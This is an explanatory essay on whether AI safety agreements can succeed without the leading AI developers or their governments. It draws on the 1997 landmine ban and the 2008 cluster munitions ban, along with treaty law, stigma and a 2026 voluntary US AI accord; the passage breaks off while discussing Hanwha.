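# Can AI safety agreements work without the leading developers signing them?

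## What it means for an agreement to lack the leading developers

In an AI safety agreement, governments or companies accept limits or duties in how they build and use artificial intelligence. The agreement can be a treaty between states, a code of practice that companies sign, or a looser joint promise. Only a few companies, now in the United States and China, build the most capable AI models. An agreement about the dangers of those models may have to start without these leading developers and without the two governments that could compel them to comply.

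Since the 1990s, groups of states have concluded several treaties on weapons, war crimes and pollution over the objections of the United States, China, Russia or India. The standard example is the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. In *Norms Without the Great Powers*, the political scientist Bower argues that the ban changed the conduct of its members and also of military powers that never joined, including the United States. It is much less clear whether an agreement on AI, a technology at the centre of great-power competition, would have the same effect.

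### A strict treaty or a wide one

Negotiators who expect a major power to resist must either write strict rules and go ahead without it, or soften the rules until it agrees to sign.

The 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is an example of the softer course. Critics often call it insufficient and unenforceable. *Deflective Cooperation*, a study of the convention's Cold War origins, interprets it more favorably, as a second-best, face-saving institution through which states managed a disagreement they could not resolve. Later talks on autonomous weapons under the same convention suggest the drawback of this approach. An article in Just Security points out that one of the few conclusions every participant would accept was already true before the meeting: no one may use such a weapon if it is incapable of lawful use.

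A forum with wide membership can still produce agreements, such as the ban on blinding laser weapons. But according to *Majorities, Not Consensus*, a policy brief from the German peace research institute IFSH, bans on landmines and cluster munitions were impossible in the forum that agreed to the laser ban, because some members opposed them.

The reason is that the convention is a consensus forum, a negotiating body in which any one participant can block a decision. In *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, the UN disarmament officials Ebo and Prizeman (2026) define consensus as the absence of formal objection, which is weaker than unanimity. A state can let a text pass, record its reservations, and later decline to join the treaty. Supporters of the rule have a serious case, because disarmament touches national security and many states think that only an outcome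 nobody opposed will be credible enough to carry out.

Consensus rules still have a poor record. The Conference on Disarmament, which must work by consensus, has been effectively paralysed since it negotiated the nuclear test ban in 1996, according to Toda Peace Institute's *Developing new mechanisms for disarmament* (2026). In March 2013 a handful of states used a consensus rule to block the Arms Trade Treaty, as the campaign group Reaching Critical Will (2013) reported from the talks. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by majority vote within days.

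Supporters of a blocked treaty can hold their own conference outside the UN, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions, or go to the General Assembly, where states can vote. Human Rights Watch (2022) recommended leaving the autonomous weapons talks for one of these alternatives because major military powers had repeatedly blocked binding proposals that most participants supported.

Leaving the talks removes the blocking states' veto and much of their reason to take part. The remaining states write the treaty themselves and choose its entry threshold, the number or weight of members it needs before it takes effect. A threshold that required the major powers to ratify would restore their veto. The failed talks may still help, since World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* cites research that such failures rally supporters and turn opinion against the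 states that blocked agreement. The landmine and cluster munitions campaigns each walked out after a single failed attempt, in 1996 and 2006.

### Consent and custom

A treaty can legally require almost nothing of a state that stays out. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 treaty that governs other treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without that state's consent. Article 35 requires the state to accept any obligation expressly and in writing. A state that has not agreed to be bound is a non-party, but if it has signed the treaty without ratifying it, Article 18 still obliges it not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

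Under Article 38, a rule that begins in a treaty can still come to bind states outside it as customary international law, the unwritten law that develops from what states do. *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (International Law Commission, 2018) lists two requirements for custom, a general practice and acceptance of that practice as law. Abstaining from something therefore creates a rule only if states abstain because they believe they have a legal duty to, not because the thing is expensive or useless to them.

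Customary law also stops developing when the states that matter most carry on as before. The Commission's commentary quotes the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on whether custom prohibited the use of nuclear weapons. The Court saw the beginnings of a belief among states that using them was illegal, but found that "the still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence" was holding back a customary ban.

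Even when a rule of customary international law forms, a state can exempt itself as a persistent objector. It must object openly while the rule is forming and keep objecting consistently afterwards. The International Law Commission does not expect a protest on every occasion, but silence when a reply is called for can count as abandoning the objection. (The Commission left open how this applies to peremptory norms, a small class of rules from which no state may depart.) A government that hosts a leading developer could therefore exempt itself from a future customary limit on AI, which makes custom look like a slow and unreliable way to bind it.

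### Four ways to reach an outsider

A treaty can put pressure on a state that isn't legally bound by it. It may do so through stigma, shared disapproval that makes a weapon or activity harder to defend. Bower argues that this works because treaties are part of a wider system of law and expectations that also includes non-parties. For example, a government that has always said it protects civilians finds it awkward to defend a weapon that most other governments have outlawed because it kills civilians.

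Members can also forbid their own companies to supply components for the banned activity and their banks to finance it. How much this hinders outsiders depends on whether members control a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that members can deny outsiders access to it. Advanced AI chip production has several chokepoints, some of them in countries that host no leading developer.

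A trade measure against non-parties is broader. The treaty itself restricts members' trade with states that stay out, so an outsider loses markets until it joins. The larger the members' combined market, the more a state loses by refusing to join.

Because jurisdiction depends on territory, members can apply their rules to anyone who acts within their borders, even if that person's or company's own government opposes the treaty. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes how this worked with oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to limit the amount of oil that tankers discharged at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks and let ports turn away or detain ships without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator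 about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect. A port can do this to any ship that tries to enter. Similarly, a member state could close its market to an AI model that failed its safety rules.

Outsiders may respond to any of these measures with backlash, meaning action to punish the agreement's members or to weaken or dismantle the agreement. The measures that hurt outsiders most seem most likely to provoke it.

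### Governments that refuse and companies that refuse

Weapons treaties mostly concern governments, which own the arsenals. In AI, companies own the models, so a government can decline to join a treaty, and a company can separately decline to sign a code or commitment that its competitors have signed. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that companies and other groups now take part in most international AI forums, but that states still set the agenda and make the decisions. The home government's choice therefore probably matters more than the company's.

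| | The developer accepts the limits | The developer refuses them |
|---|---|---|
| **Its home government joins** | National law backs a willing company. The main difficulty is checking compliance. | The government can legislate and prosecute. The company can lobby, sue or try to move. |
| **Its home government stays out** | The promise lasts as long as the company wants to keep it, and rivals need not match it. | Other states have only stigma, supply, trade and jurisdiction to work with. |

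A government that joins an agreement against the wishes of its own industry may not keep to it. Downs and colleagues concluded that the most conspicuous cause of violations of the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, was pressure from domestic interest groups, which made protectionism politically rewarding. AI developers would be a powerful interest group in either country.

A willing company under an unwilling government has a different problem. It can restrain itself, but it cannot make its rivals do the same.

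### The position in December 2026

American developers were close to that last situation at the end of 2026. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, while superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

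The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Its text allows that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the US government's arrangement for reviewing frontier models, the most advanced ones, is also voluntary. The Accord's four layers concern how companies check their models and do not limit what they may build. All six signatories are American, so the Accord does not cover China's developers.

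Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, has since asked for more in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and would let the government block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

No treaty or national law in force sets a binding limit on frontier development. Natorski, whose survey runs to mid-2025, describes the AI commitments states have negotiated as soft law, which carries no legal obligation. The European Union's AI Act is binding, though some companies declined to sign its accompanying voluntary code.

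### Telling a treaty's effect from coincidence

Suppose a treaty takes effect and a state outside it later stops the activity the treaty bans. The treaty may have caused the state to stop, or the state may have been stopping anyway.

The obvious check is to compare what outsiders did before and after the agreement, and the trend matters more than the level. Downs and colleagues describe a cautionary case, the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on gases that damage the ozone layer. Emissions fell a lot, but most of the cuts came before ratification, and the economists they cite thought polluters had been ready to make them voluntarily.

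When judging an agreement's effect, it also helps to ask what else changed. The START agreements cut American and Soviet nuclear delivery vehicles by about 30 percent and warheads by about 40 percent. These cuts look like a large effect when measured against the Cold War trend, but that comparison relies partly on the plans of the Soviet Union, which then ceased to exist.

The way governments outside an agreement justify their conduct is also evidence of whether its rules influence them. A government that denies using a banned weapon, or pleads exceptional circumstances, is treating the rule as something it has to answer to, unlike one that openly defends the weapon. Governments can easily say things they don't mean, so this evidence is strongest when they also do something expensive, such as destroying a stockpile or closing a production line.

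Downs and colleagues raise a harder objection, which applies to members as well as outsiders. They argue that states mostly choose treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. Other scholars had observed that states usually comply with treaties even when nobody enforces them, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who backed budget cuts that cost her district's orchestras most of their rehearsals. She counts the mistakes at concerts there and in a rival district that made no cuts, and finds about equally few in both, but overlooks that her own district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. SALT II, the 1979 arms agreement, is an example of an undemanding treaty, because it let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 percent, much as both sides had planned.

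One measure of a treaty's "depth" is the distance between what it requires and what states would have done without it. A simple model shows why deeper treaties need enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. Each gains if both keep the agreement, but gains more in the short run by cheating, and the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as the cuts get deeper. A country keeps the agreement only if it would lose at least as much from being punished as it would gain by cheating. If each country values next period's income at 95 percent of this period's, two periods of punishment will sustain a cut of 5 percent, and permanent punishment will sustain a cut of at most about 37 percent.

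The argument has limits. The paper concedes that new ideas, technologies and prices have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined, though governments do not know how to produce such changes on demand. It also predates the landmine ban by a year, which Bower offers as evidence against theories that rely on enforcement by leading states.

The objection does not favour a weak treaty that everyone signs, either. Downs and colleagues suggest that a smaller group, without the states most likely to cheat, might set and enforce deeper rules. They answer "We do not know" to the question of whether states must choose between depth and breadth. For AI, their point applies most to middle powers, which are states with significant diplomatic or economic influence that host no leading developer. Such a state would give up very little by agreeing to ban frontier development,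 so its signature would be weak evidence of anything. It would give something up if it also agreed to withhold chip supplies, investment or market access from the developers who stayed out.

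## The 1997 landmine ban

An antipersonnel landmine is a small explosive charge that goes off when a person steps on it or comes close. Until the 1990s most armies regarded it as an ordinary weapon, like an artillery shell. *Authority in the Breach* (Bower 2011) cites estimates by the US State Department and anti-mine campaigners that armies laid between 2.5 million and 4 million a year from the 1970s to the 1990s. The paper is an early conference draft, and most of its counts come from Landmine Monitor, the campaigners' annual survey. A treaty abolishing such a common weapon was demanding, or "deep" in Downs and colleagues' sense, at least for states that expected to fight.

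### How the treaty was made

Several charities and human rights organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Two years later, Bill Clinton became the first world leader to call for the eventual elimination of antipersonnel mines. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons was the obvious place to negotiate, since its members were about to review its rules on mines. But they made decisions by consensus, and the review ended in May 1996 without a ban.

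It produced Amended Protocol II, a set of restrictions that the main military powers could accept. Under these rules, an army may scatter antipersonnel mines from aircraft or artillery only if the mines destroy and deactivate themselves and ordinary detectors can find them. The army must also record its minefields and deal with them after the fighting ends. China's delegation said the measures would "effectively prevent the irresponsible use of landmines," implying that the problem was careless armies and that the weapon itself was acceptable.

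Canada offered another route at a conference it held in Ottawa in October 1996. At the end, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return by December 1997 to sign a ban they had yet to negotiate. This gave the talks a deadline and left the drafting to governments that accepted the aim. Campaigners lobbied those governments at home and attended the negotiations as observers. Bower describes the result as a partnership between civil society and middle powers. The campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997.

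The final negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let two-thirds of the delegations outvote the rest. The United States proposed several amendments. It wanted an exception for South Korea, where mines helped defend the border with the North. It also wanted to keep weapons that scatter antipersonnel mines among anti-tank mines, so that enemy soldiers could not easily clear a path for their tanks. American diplomats considered antipersonnel mines vital for both purposes. They also asked for the right to delay compliance for nine years and for an easier way to withdraw.

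The other delegations would not agree, and the United States did not sign. According to Bower, negotiators had calculated that a ban without exceptions for particular places or periods would do enough good to make up for losing important members. Granting an exception for Korea would also have made it hard to refuse one to other governments with a dangerous border.

The treaty forbids members to use, produce, stockpile or transfer mines that their victims set off. Members have four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear mined land. The treaty could take effect once any 40 states had ratified it, and it did so in March 1999. The United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and Iran did not join.

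### What non-parties did

By Bower's count, 17 states laid antipersonnel mines between 1997 and 1999, and only one, Senegal, had ratified the treaty at the time. From 2007, only Russia and Myanmar still laid mines as a regular part of their operations. Russia then appears to have stopped, leaving Myanmar as the only government using them in 2009 and 2010. Thirty-nine states were still outside the treaty when Bower was writing.

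The decline happened even though wars continued. Bower cites a tally of 32 armed conflicts involving a state in 2007 alone, and many governments that had once relied on mines were fighting without them. One weakness of the figures is that they count states rather than mines, so a government that laid a few dozen counts as much as one that laid a million. They also combine non-parties that changed their conduct with states that joined the treaty, although Bower says that in many cases states changed their conduct before joining.

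Production also fell. More than 50 states have made antipersonnel mines at some time. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) lists 12 that still make them or have not ruled it out, none of them parties to the treaty. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be producing or developing them. China is on the list because it has never promised to stop, though the Monitor has no evidence that it is making any now.

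Open trade in mines has become rare. Under transfers, the same findings list only American shipments to Ukraine in 2024 and an Iranian advertisement offering mines for export.

Members and non-members differ more sharply on stockpiles. Ninety-four members have finished destroying theirs, more than 55 million mines in all, while several non-members kept very large stocks. The United States has about three million antipersonnel mines, according to *Understanding Landmines*, a briefing from the Quaker lobbying group FCNL. While keeping these mines, it also became the world's leading funder of mine clearance in other countries (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*).

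### How non-parties defended themselves

Bower also studied non-parties' official statements about mines. Nearly all accepted that mines were a lasting danger to civilians, and only Myanmar and Uzbekistan seem not to have said so. Up to 2011, no state had voted against the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the treaty, and China had voted for it. Nepal, a non-party whose army had used mines, called their use "an act of severe criminal nature."

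States outside the treaty often denied accusations that they had laid mines. Georgia insisted that its forces kept strictly to a moratorium, even though it had no treaty obligation. In the wars between Eritrea and Ethiopia and between Georgia and Russia, the warring sides appear to have used accusations of mine-laying to discredit each other. Bower points out that such accusations make sense only if many people already think mines are worse than other weapons.

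Other governments admitted using mines but cited special circumstances. Sri Lanka said that an internal war had forced its army to lay them, only for defence and in minefields it had marked and recorded. Azerbaijan and Eritrea made similar statements. Bower, following the political scientist Richard Price, takes such denials and excuses as signs that the rule still has force. The excuses would have weakened the ban if other governments had accepted them, but according to Bower none did.

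Russia does not fit this account well. It openly acknowledged laying mines "to protect facilities of high importance" in Chechnya, Dagestan and Tajikistan and along the Georgian border, and presented this as routine. When it apparently stopped, it did not renounce its earlier practice or promise not to resume. China, India, Israel, Pakistan and the United States also claimed a continuing right to use mines. China argued in 1999 that mines mattered most to countries like itself that lacked advanced defensive weapons. India and South Korea argued that mines could be more humane than the force they would otherwise have to use.

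Most of these governments said they preferred Amended Protocol II. Bower regards the protocol as a rival to the ban because it lets governments claim to have met their humanitarian duties while keeping the weapon. He also sees this steady preference as the nearest thing to persistent objection to a customary ban. If that is right, the major powers' polite statements about the treaty's goals brought them little closer to being bound by it.

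### American policy since 1991

US forces last used antipersonnel mines on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War, when they deployed 117,634 in Iraq and Kuwait, according to FCNL. The only known use since then was in 2002, when special operations troops in Afghanistan used mines while waiting for a helicopter to pick them up, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. FCNL also mentions reports that American troops used Claymore mines in Afghanistan in 2009 and 2010. The treaty allows Claymores if a soldier detonates them, but forbids them if the victim sets them off, for instance by hitting a tripwire.

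When Bower was writing, the use in Afghanistan was only an allegation. He thought proof would be a significant setback for the ban. But he also thought the uncertainty suggested that American officials wanted to hide what they had done, and so felt some pressure from a rule they had never accepted. This second claim is hard to test, because armies keep many things about special operations secret, including things nobody would object to.

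American policy has changed with almost every president. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, and Clinton supported a ban in principle but refused to sign the 1997 treaty. In 2004 the Bush administration announced that it would not join because the treaty would take away "a needed military capability." It argued that the real problem was persistent mines, which stay live for decades, and that mines with a self-destruct timer were acceptable. That argument depends on the timers working, and FCNL cites the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, as finding that such mines failed in the Gulf War at 150 times the rate the Pentagon had reported.

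Barack Obama brought US policy closest to the treaty. In June 2014 his administration said it would no longer produce or acquire antipersonnel mines, and in September it gave up using them anywhere but the Korean peninsula, according to the Stimson Center's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines*. Donald Trump's administration reversed this in 2020 and allowed self-destructing mines in any region. It also let regional commanders authorise their use, which had previously required the president's approval, the Arms Control Association reported. In June 2022 Joe Biden returned to following the treaty's main terms outside Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024).

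Biden then made his own exception, announcing in November and December 2024 that the United States would send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. This ended a 32-year export moratorium. Ukraine is a member of the treaty, which forbids it to acquire the mines.

Trump's second administration went further. In a Pentagon memo dated 2 December 2025 (Department of War, 2025), Pete Hegseth rescinded Biden's policy and called landmines "a force multiplier." His interim rules have no geographic limits. Regional commanders may authorise mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances" and need only notify him afterwards. The services may destroy stockpiled mines only if the mines are unsafe or no longer work. The memo also ordered a review to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days, and the interim rules last until Hegseth signs one.

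The interim policy still rules out persistent mines in combat, and requires every mine to destroy itself within 30 days and to have a backup that deactivates it. Hegseth justified these limits partly by American obligations under Amended Protocol II, and noted that they are stricter than the protocol in some respects. So the restrictions that have lasted through the recent changes of president resemble the weaker agreement, which the United States helped write and accepted, more than the stronger one it refused. This is an argument for negotiating in a consensus forum, although the protocol might have mattered less to Washington if there had been no total ban alongside it.

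In March 2026 the United States appears to have dropped anti-tank mines near the Iranian city of Shiraz. CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines* cites weapons experts who identified them from photographs as part of the Gator system, which only the United States was known to have in that war. The treaty does not cover anti-tank mines, but Gator dispensers often hold antipersonnel mines as well, and Gator is one of the mixed systems that American negotiators had tried to protect at Oslo. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the photographs showed no sign of antipersonnel mines. US Central Command declined to comment. Human Rights Watch asked in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) whether US forces had also used antipersonnel mines, and what American policy now was.

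### Stigma or lack of need

Bower attributes the decline in mine use to the stigma that the campaign and the treaty attached to the weapon. Price tests for this kind of influence by asking whether a new rule "induces states to engage in practices they would not otherwise perform." A sceptic could reply that most of the armies that stopped using mines had little need for them at the time.

Much of the American record supports the sceptic. The United States ended large-scale use of landmines in 1991 and exports in 1992, several years before there was a treaty. The ban may have helped to prolong this restraint, but it cannot have started it. Presidents also seem to have given up mines where they needed them least. In the decades after 1992, American forces mostly fought weaker opponents and were often on the attack, whereas mines mainly help an army to hold ground. American planners most expected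 to defend a long front against a large army in Korea, and even Obama and Biden kept the option of using mines there.

Mines had not necessarily become obsolete. According to Hegseth's memo, they help a defending force with fewer soldiers slow attackers and push them towards places where other weapons can hit them. Ukraine's commanders have had to do exactly this. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Landmine Casualties Hit 4-Year High as States Exit Ban Treaty* reports that when Ukraine announced in June 2025 that it would stop observing the treaty, military analysts said the step could help slow Russian advances. The value of mines depends on the war, so it matters which wars non-parties were fighting when they abstained. Bower's figures show that wars continued after 1997, but not how many of those wars mines would have affected much.

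Some of the evidence still favours Bower and Price. Georgia's denials and Sri Lanka's excuses are easier to explain if mines carried a stigma, because an army that merely has no use for a weapon doesn't need to deny using it. Stigma may also have changed who made the decision. Bower argued that mines had become so politically sensitive that any American decision to use them would go to the most senior officials, which made use less likely. The decision did belong to the president until the 2020 policy removed that requirement. Biden's policy restored much of the earlier restraint, and the 2025 policy removed it again. None of these changes involved a vote in Congress, and there was no treaty to leave.

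Stigma probably made mines awkward to use when the military gain was small. Non-parties that badly needed mines but held back because of the stigma are much harder to find. Bower's best candidates were Finland, Poland and Lebanon, which were outside the treaty in 2011, had historically aggressive neighbours and had not mined their borders. But Finland and Poland were not under threat of invasion at the time, and both have since had to reconsider their positions on mines.

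### The return of mine warfare

Russia has used antipersonnel mines extensively in Ukraine since its invasion in February 2022. In retrospect, its refusal to renounce mines was a better guide to its intentions than its two years without recorded use. Myanmar's army has also increased its use of mines. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), which covers the findings of Landmine Monitor 2026, names five governments that recently laid new mines: Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. Of these, only Ukraine is a member of the treaty. The total is up from one government in 2009–10 but down from 17 in the late 1990s.

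Mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10 percent more than in 2024 and the highest total since 2020, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary by the mine-clearance charity MAG. About 84 percent of the victims were civilians.

The total is a poor measure of new mine-laying, because it includes casualties from old mines and leftover bombs and shells. In Syria casualties rose by more than half, to 1,602, as civilians went home after the fall of the Assad government. Myanmar had the most casualties of any country, 1,891, down from 2,029 the year before. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's narrower count of casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines is better evidence of a revival. It tripled between 2020 and 2024, to 1,540, the most since 2011.

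Production is likely to grow as well. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making antipersonnel mines now that they have left the treaty, and Estonia and Latvia intend to acquire them. Poland has said it might need a million to secure its borders with Russia and Belarus, according to FCNL. In Ukraine, companies and individuals appear to be making mines already, though the Monitor's evidence comes from social media.

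### How a member can leave

Article 20 of the treaty allows any member to withdraw if it gives notice, with its reasons, to the other members, the UN and the Security Council. The withdrawal takes effect six months later. If the member is in an armed conflict at that point, it remains bound until the conflict ends.

In March 2025 ministers from Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the landmine ban together, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. (Lithuania had already left the separate ban on cluster munitions.) All five governments submitted their withdrawal notices between 27 June and 20 August. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had left by the end of December 2025, and Finland and Poland by early 2026. These were the first withdrawals from the landmine ban, and according to Abramson, no humanitarian disarmament treaty had lost so many members before.

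Ukraine could not withdraw in the same way because it was already at war. In July 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending the operation of the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for this. At their annual meeting in December, which Ukraine did not attend, the other members rejected the suspension and affirmed in their final report that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation." They imposed no penalty and only called on Ukraine to engage further. The limit on wartime withdrawal therefore kept Ukraine legally bound but did not stop it from using mines.

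The limit may also have encouraged the other five to leave. It was written to hold members to their promises in wartime, but it means that a government that fears an invasion and wants the option of using mines has to leave well before the fighting starts. Without the limit, some of the five might have waited to see whether they needed mines at all.

### Why members left

The departing governments cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the security situation in their region. The United States decided to send banned mines to Ukraine a few months before the first of these governments moved to leave. That decision probably made leaving easier to defend, but the governments did not give it as a reason.

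All five are on or near Russia's borders, and governments elsewhere have not followed them. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined during the same period, so the treaty still has 162 members. At the December meeting, the members expressed "regret" at the withdrawals. New Zealand, also speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the text was too weak. The stigma against landmines still seems to hold where governments do not expect a land war.

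Finland and Poland are the most instructive cases. Both joined in 2012, soon after Russia appeared to have stopped laying mines, and both left once Russia had become a much greater danger. Downs and colleagues would say that they joined when membership demanded little of them, which is partly right. But members did have to destroy their stockpiles. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor names only Greece and Ukraine as having failed to do so on time, which means the five states that left had given up weapons that they must now replace. They kept to the ban for years and left when they thought it endangered them. The treaty could not penalize Russia for staying out, and it did not promise any help to a member that a non-party threatened.

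The five countries left because Russia, which had not joined the treaty, was a general military threat, rather than because it had mines and they did not. Wider membership of the ban would not have removed that threat. A mine is mostly a defence against an advancing army, and it works whether or not that army has mines of its own. If Russia had joined the treaty and obeyed it, Poland might still have wanted a minefield on its border.

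An AI agreement could be more fragile in this respect, because a government may want an advanced model because a rival has one. But it could also be harder to abandon. Finland, Lithuania and Poland could plan to make mines as soon as the treaty no longer bound them, since mines are a cheap, old technology. A middle power that left an AI agreement would need many advanced chips before it could create a leading developer of its own.

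## The 2008 cluster munitions ban

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell, rocket or missile that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. When used near a town, they hit civilians as readily as soldiers. Many don't explode on landing and can kill people years later, as landmines do. The treaty banning cluster munitions followed the model of the landmine ban and, like it, went ahead without the United States, Russia or China. It is the best evidence of how such a treaty affects arms manufacturers in countries that refuse to join.

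### The Oslo process

Norway and several like-minded governments began negotiating outside the UN's consensus forum in late 2006. They worked with UN agencies, the Red Cross and the Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups founded in 2003. This "Oslo process" produced a treaty in Dublin in May 2008, which took effect in August 2010. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions. They have eight years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear contaminated land, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025).

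The United States did not take part in the talks, even as an observer, but it tried to influence the result. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* (2020) describes leaked diplomatic cables that show American officials lobbying allies during the talks, especially about joint military operations. The United States preferred a weaker agreement in the consensus forum. That agreement would have exempted weapons whose manufacturers reported a failure rate of 1 percent, and would have let governments keep using all the others for 12 years. The forum failed to adopt it in 2011, so non-parties have no rival agreement on cluster munitions to point to, although they have one on landmines.

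Allies of the United States worried that a member's soldiers might break the treaty by fighting beside Americans who used cluster munitions. Article 21 therefore lets members take part in operations with non-parties that might use them. Members still may not use the weapon themselves, or expressly ask for its use when the choice of munitions is entirely theirs. They must also encourage non-parties to join the treaty and try to discourage them from using cluster munitions. Twenty-three of NATO's 32 states now belong to the treaty, and so many would probably not have joined without this clause.

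The treaty still caused some trouble for American forces in Europe. The United States removed its cluster munitions from Norway in 2010, and Britain said the same year that no foreign stocks remained on its territory. But American cables from 2008 also mention stocks in Italy and Spain. Japan's government held that it could not compel American forces on its soil to do anything about theirs.

The other compromise was in the definition of a cluster munition. Article 2 excludes weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, seeks out a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. This exempts the Swedish-made BONUS artillery shell, which carries two submunitions with sensors. The American CBU-105 bomb also uses sensors but is not exempt, because it releases 40 smaller warheads.

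The exemption also mattered to the United States, which has not joined the treaty. In 2018 the US Army began buying BONUS shells to fill gaps left by the loss of its older cluster shells, and by 2020 it was spending $245 million on 3,379 of them. Under a 2017 Pentagon policy, a new cluster weapon can qualify for purchase in any of three ways, one of which is that the treaty does not prohibit it. The Pentagon thus adopted, as one of its three tests, a definition it had no part in writing.

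### Textron stops production

Textron, an American industrial group, made the CBU-105 and was the last manufacturer of cluster munitions in the United States. It announced on 30 August 2016 that it would stop making them. In *Statement during the Open Society Foundations' Event*, Wareham (2016) gave the campaigners' explanation, which was that they had "collectively convinced" the company and that the treaty's existence was crucial, "even if Textron will never admit it."

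Textron's *Form 8-K* (2016), filed with the American stock market regulator, gives a different reason for the closure, "reduced orders." It adds that sales had depended on foreign customers, and that the "current political environment" had made it difficult to get the approval these foreign sales needed from the president and Congress. The closure was part of a wider cost-cutting plan that also merged two of the group's industrial businesses.

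Orders began to fall before the treaty. The Pentagon last budgeted for new cluster munitions in 2007, which left Textron dependent on exports. *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production* (Abramson and Jensen, 2016) lists the countries with which the United States announced deals: India, Oman, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. None of them has joined the treaty. Some orders were large, such as South Korea's purchase of 367 bombs for $325 million in 2012, but the US government last notified Congress of a sale in July 2015. Inside Defense reported that Textron had two orders left to complete when it decided to stop production. The treaty probably contributed to the shortage of customers, since it had ruled out sales to most of NATO.

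Export limits made things worse for the company. Since December 2007, American law has allowed exports only of cluster munitions that leave no more than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded, and buyers must promise not to use them where civilians are present. Officials thought only the CBU-105 was reliable enough. A Saudi-led coalition used it in Yemen in 2015, and Human Rights Watch found several that had failed to scatter or explode properly. It also found attacks in civilian areas. The White House suspended transfers to Saudi Arabia in May 2016. In June the House of Representatives voted 216 to 204 against an amendment to strengthen the suspension.

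Stigma is easiest to see in that vote. Members of Congress who disliked the war in Yemen could have objected to any of the coalition's bombs, but this amendment singled out cluster munitions.

The evidence for investor pressure is weaker. *Success for Cluster Munitions Divestment* (Conn, 2016) quotes a financial analyst who thought the weapon had limited which foreign funds could own Textron shares, and that dropping it might open up "most of Europe." But the analyst was describing a benefit of the decision after Textron had made it. The ethics council of Norway's sovereign wealth fund had recommended excluding Textron in 2008, and the company kept making the bomb for another eight years. In 2016, 49 financial institutions still had a total of about $12.4 billion invested in the company.

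Textron never conceded the moral argument. Its spokesman called the bomb "smart, reliable" and fully compliant with American law, according to an AFP story published by ARY News, *Last US cluster-bomb maker to stop production* (2016). Textron most likely stopped production because the loss of American orders had weakened the business and stigma then threatened sales to its remaining customers. If the Pentagon had still been buying, Textron could probably have withstood the protests and the loss of shareholders.

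Investors had a clearer influence on Singapore Technologies Engineering, which gave up cluster munitions in 2015 even though Singapore had not joined the treaty. The company's president explained the decision partly by saying that "we often get asked by the investment community" about its position.

### Hanwha sells its business

Hanwha is a South Korean group whose businesses range from artillery to solar panels. South Korea has refused to join the treaty because of the threat from North Korea, and Hanwha used to supply the country's army with cluster munitions, including 42,800 artillery shells in 2011, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Korea, Republic of*.

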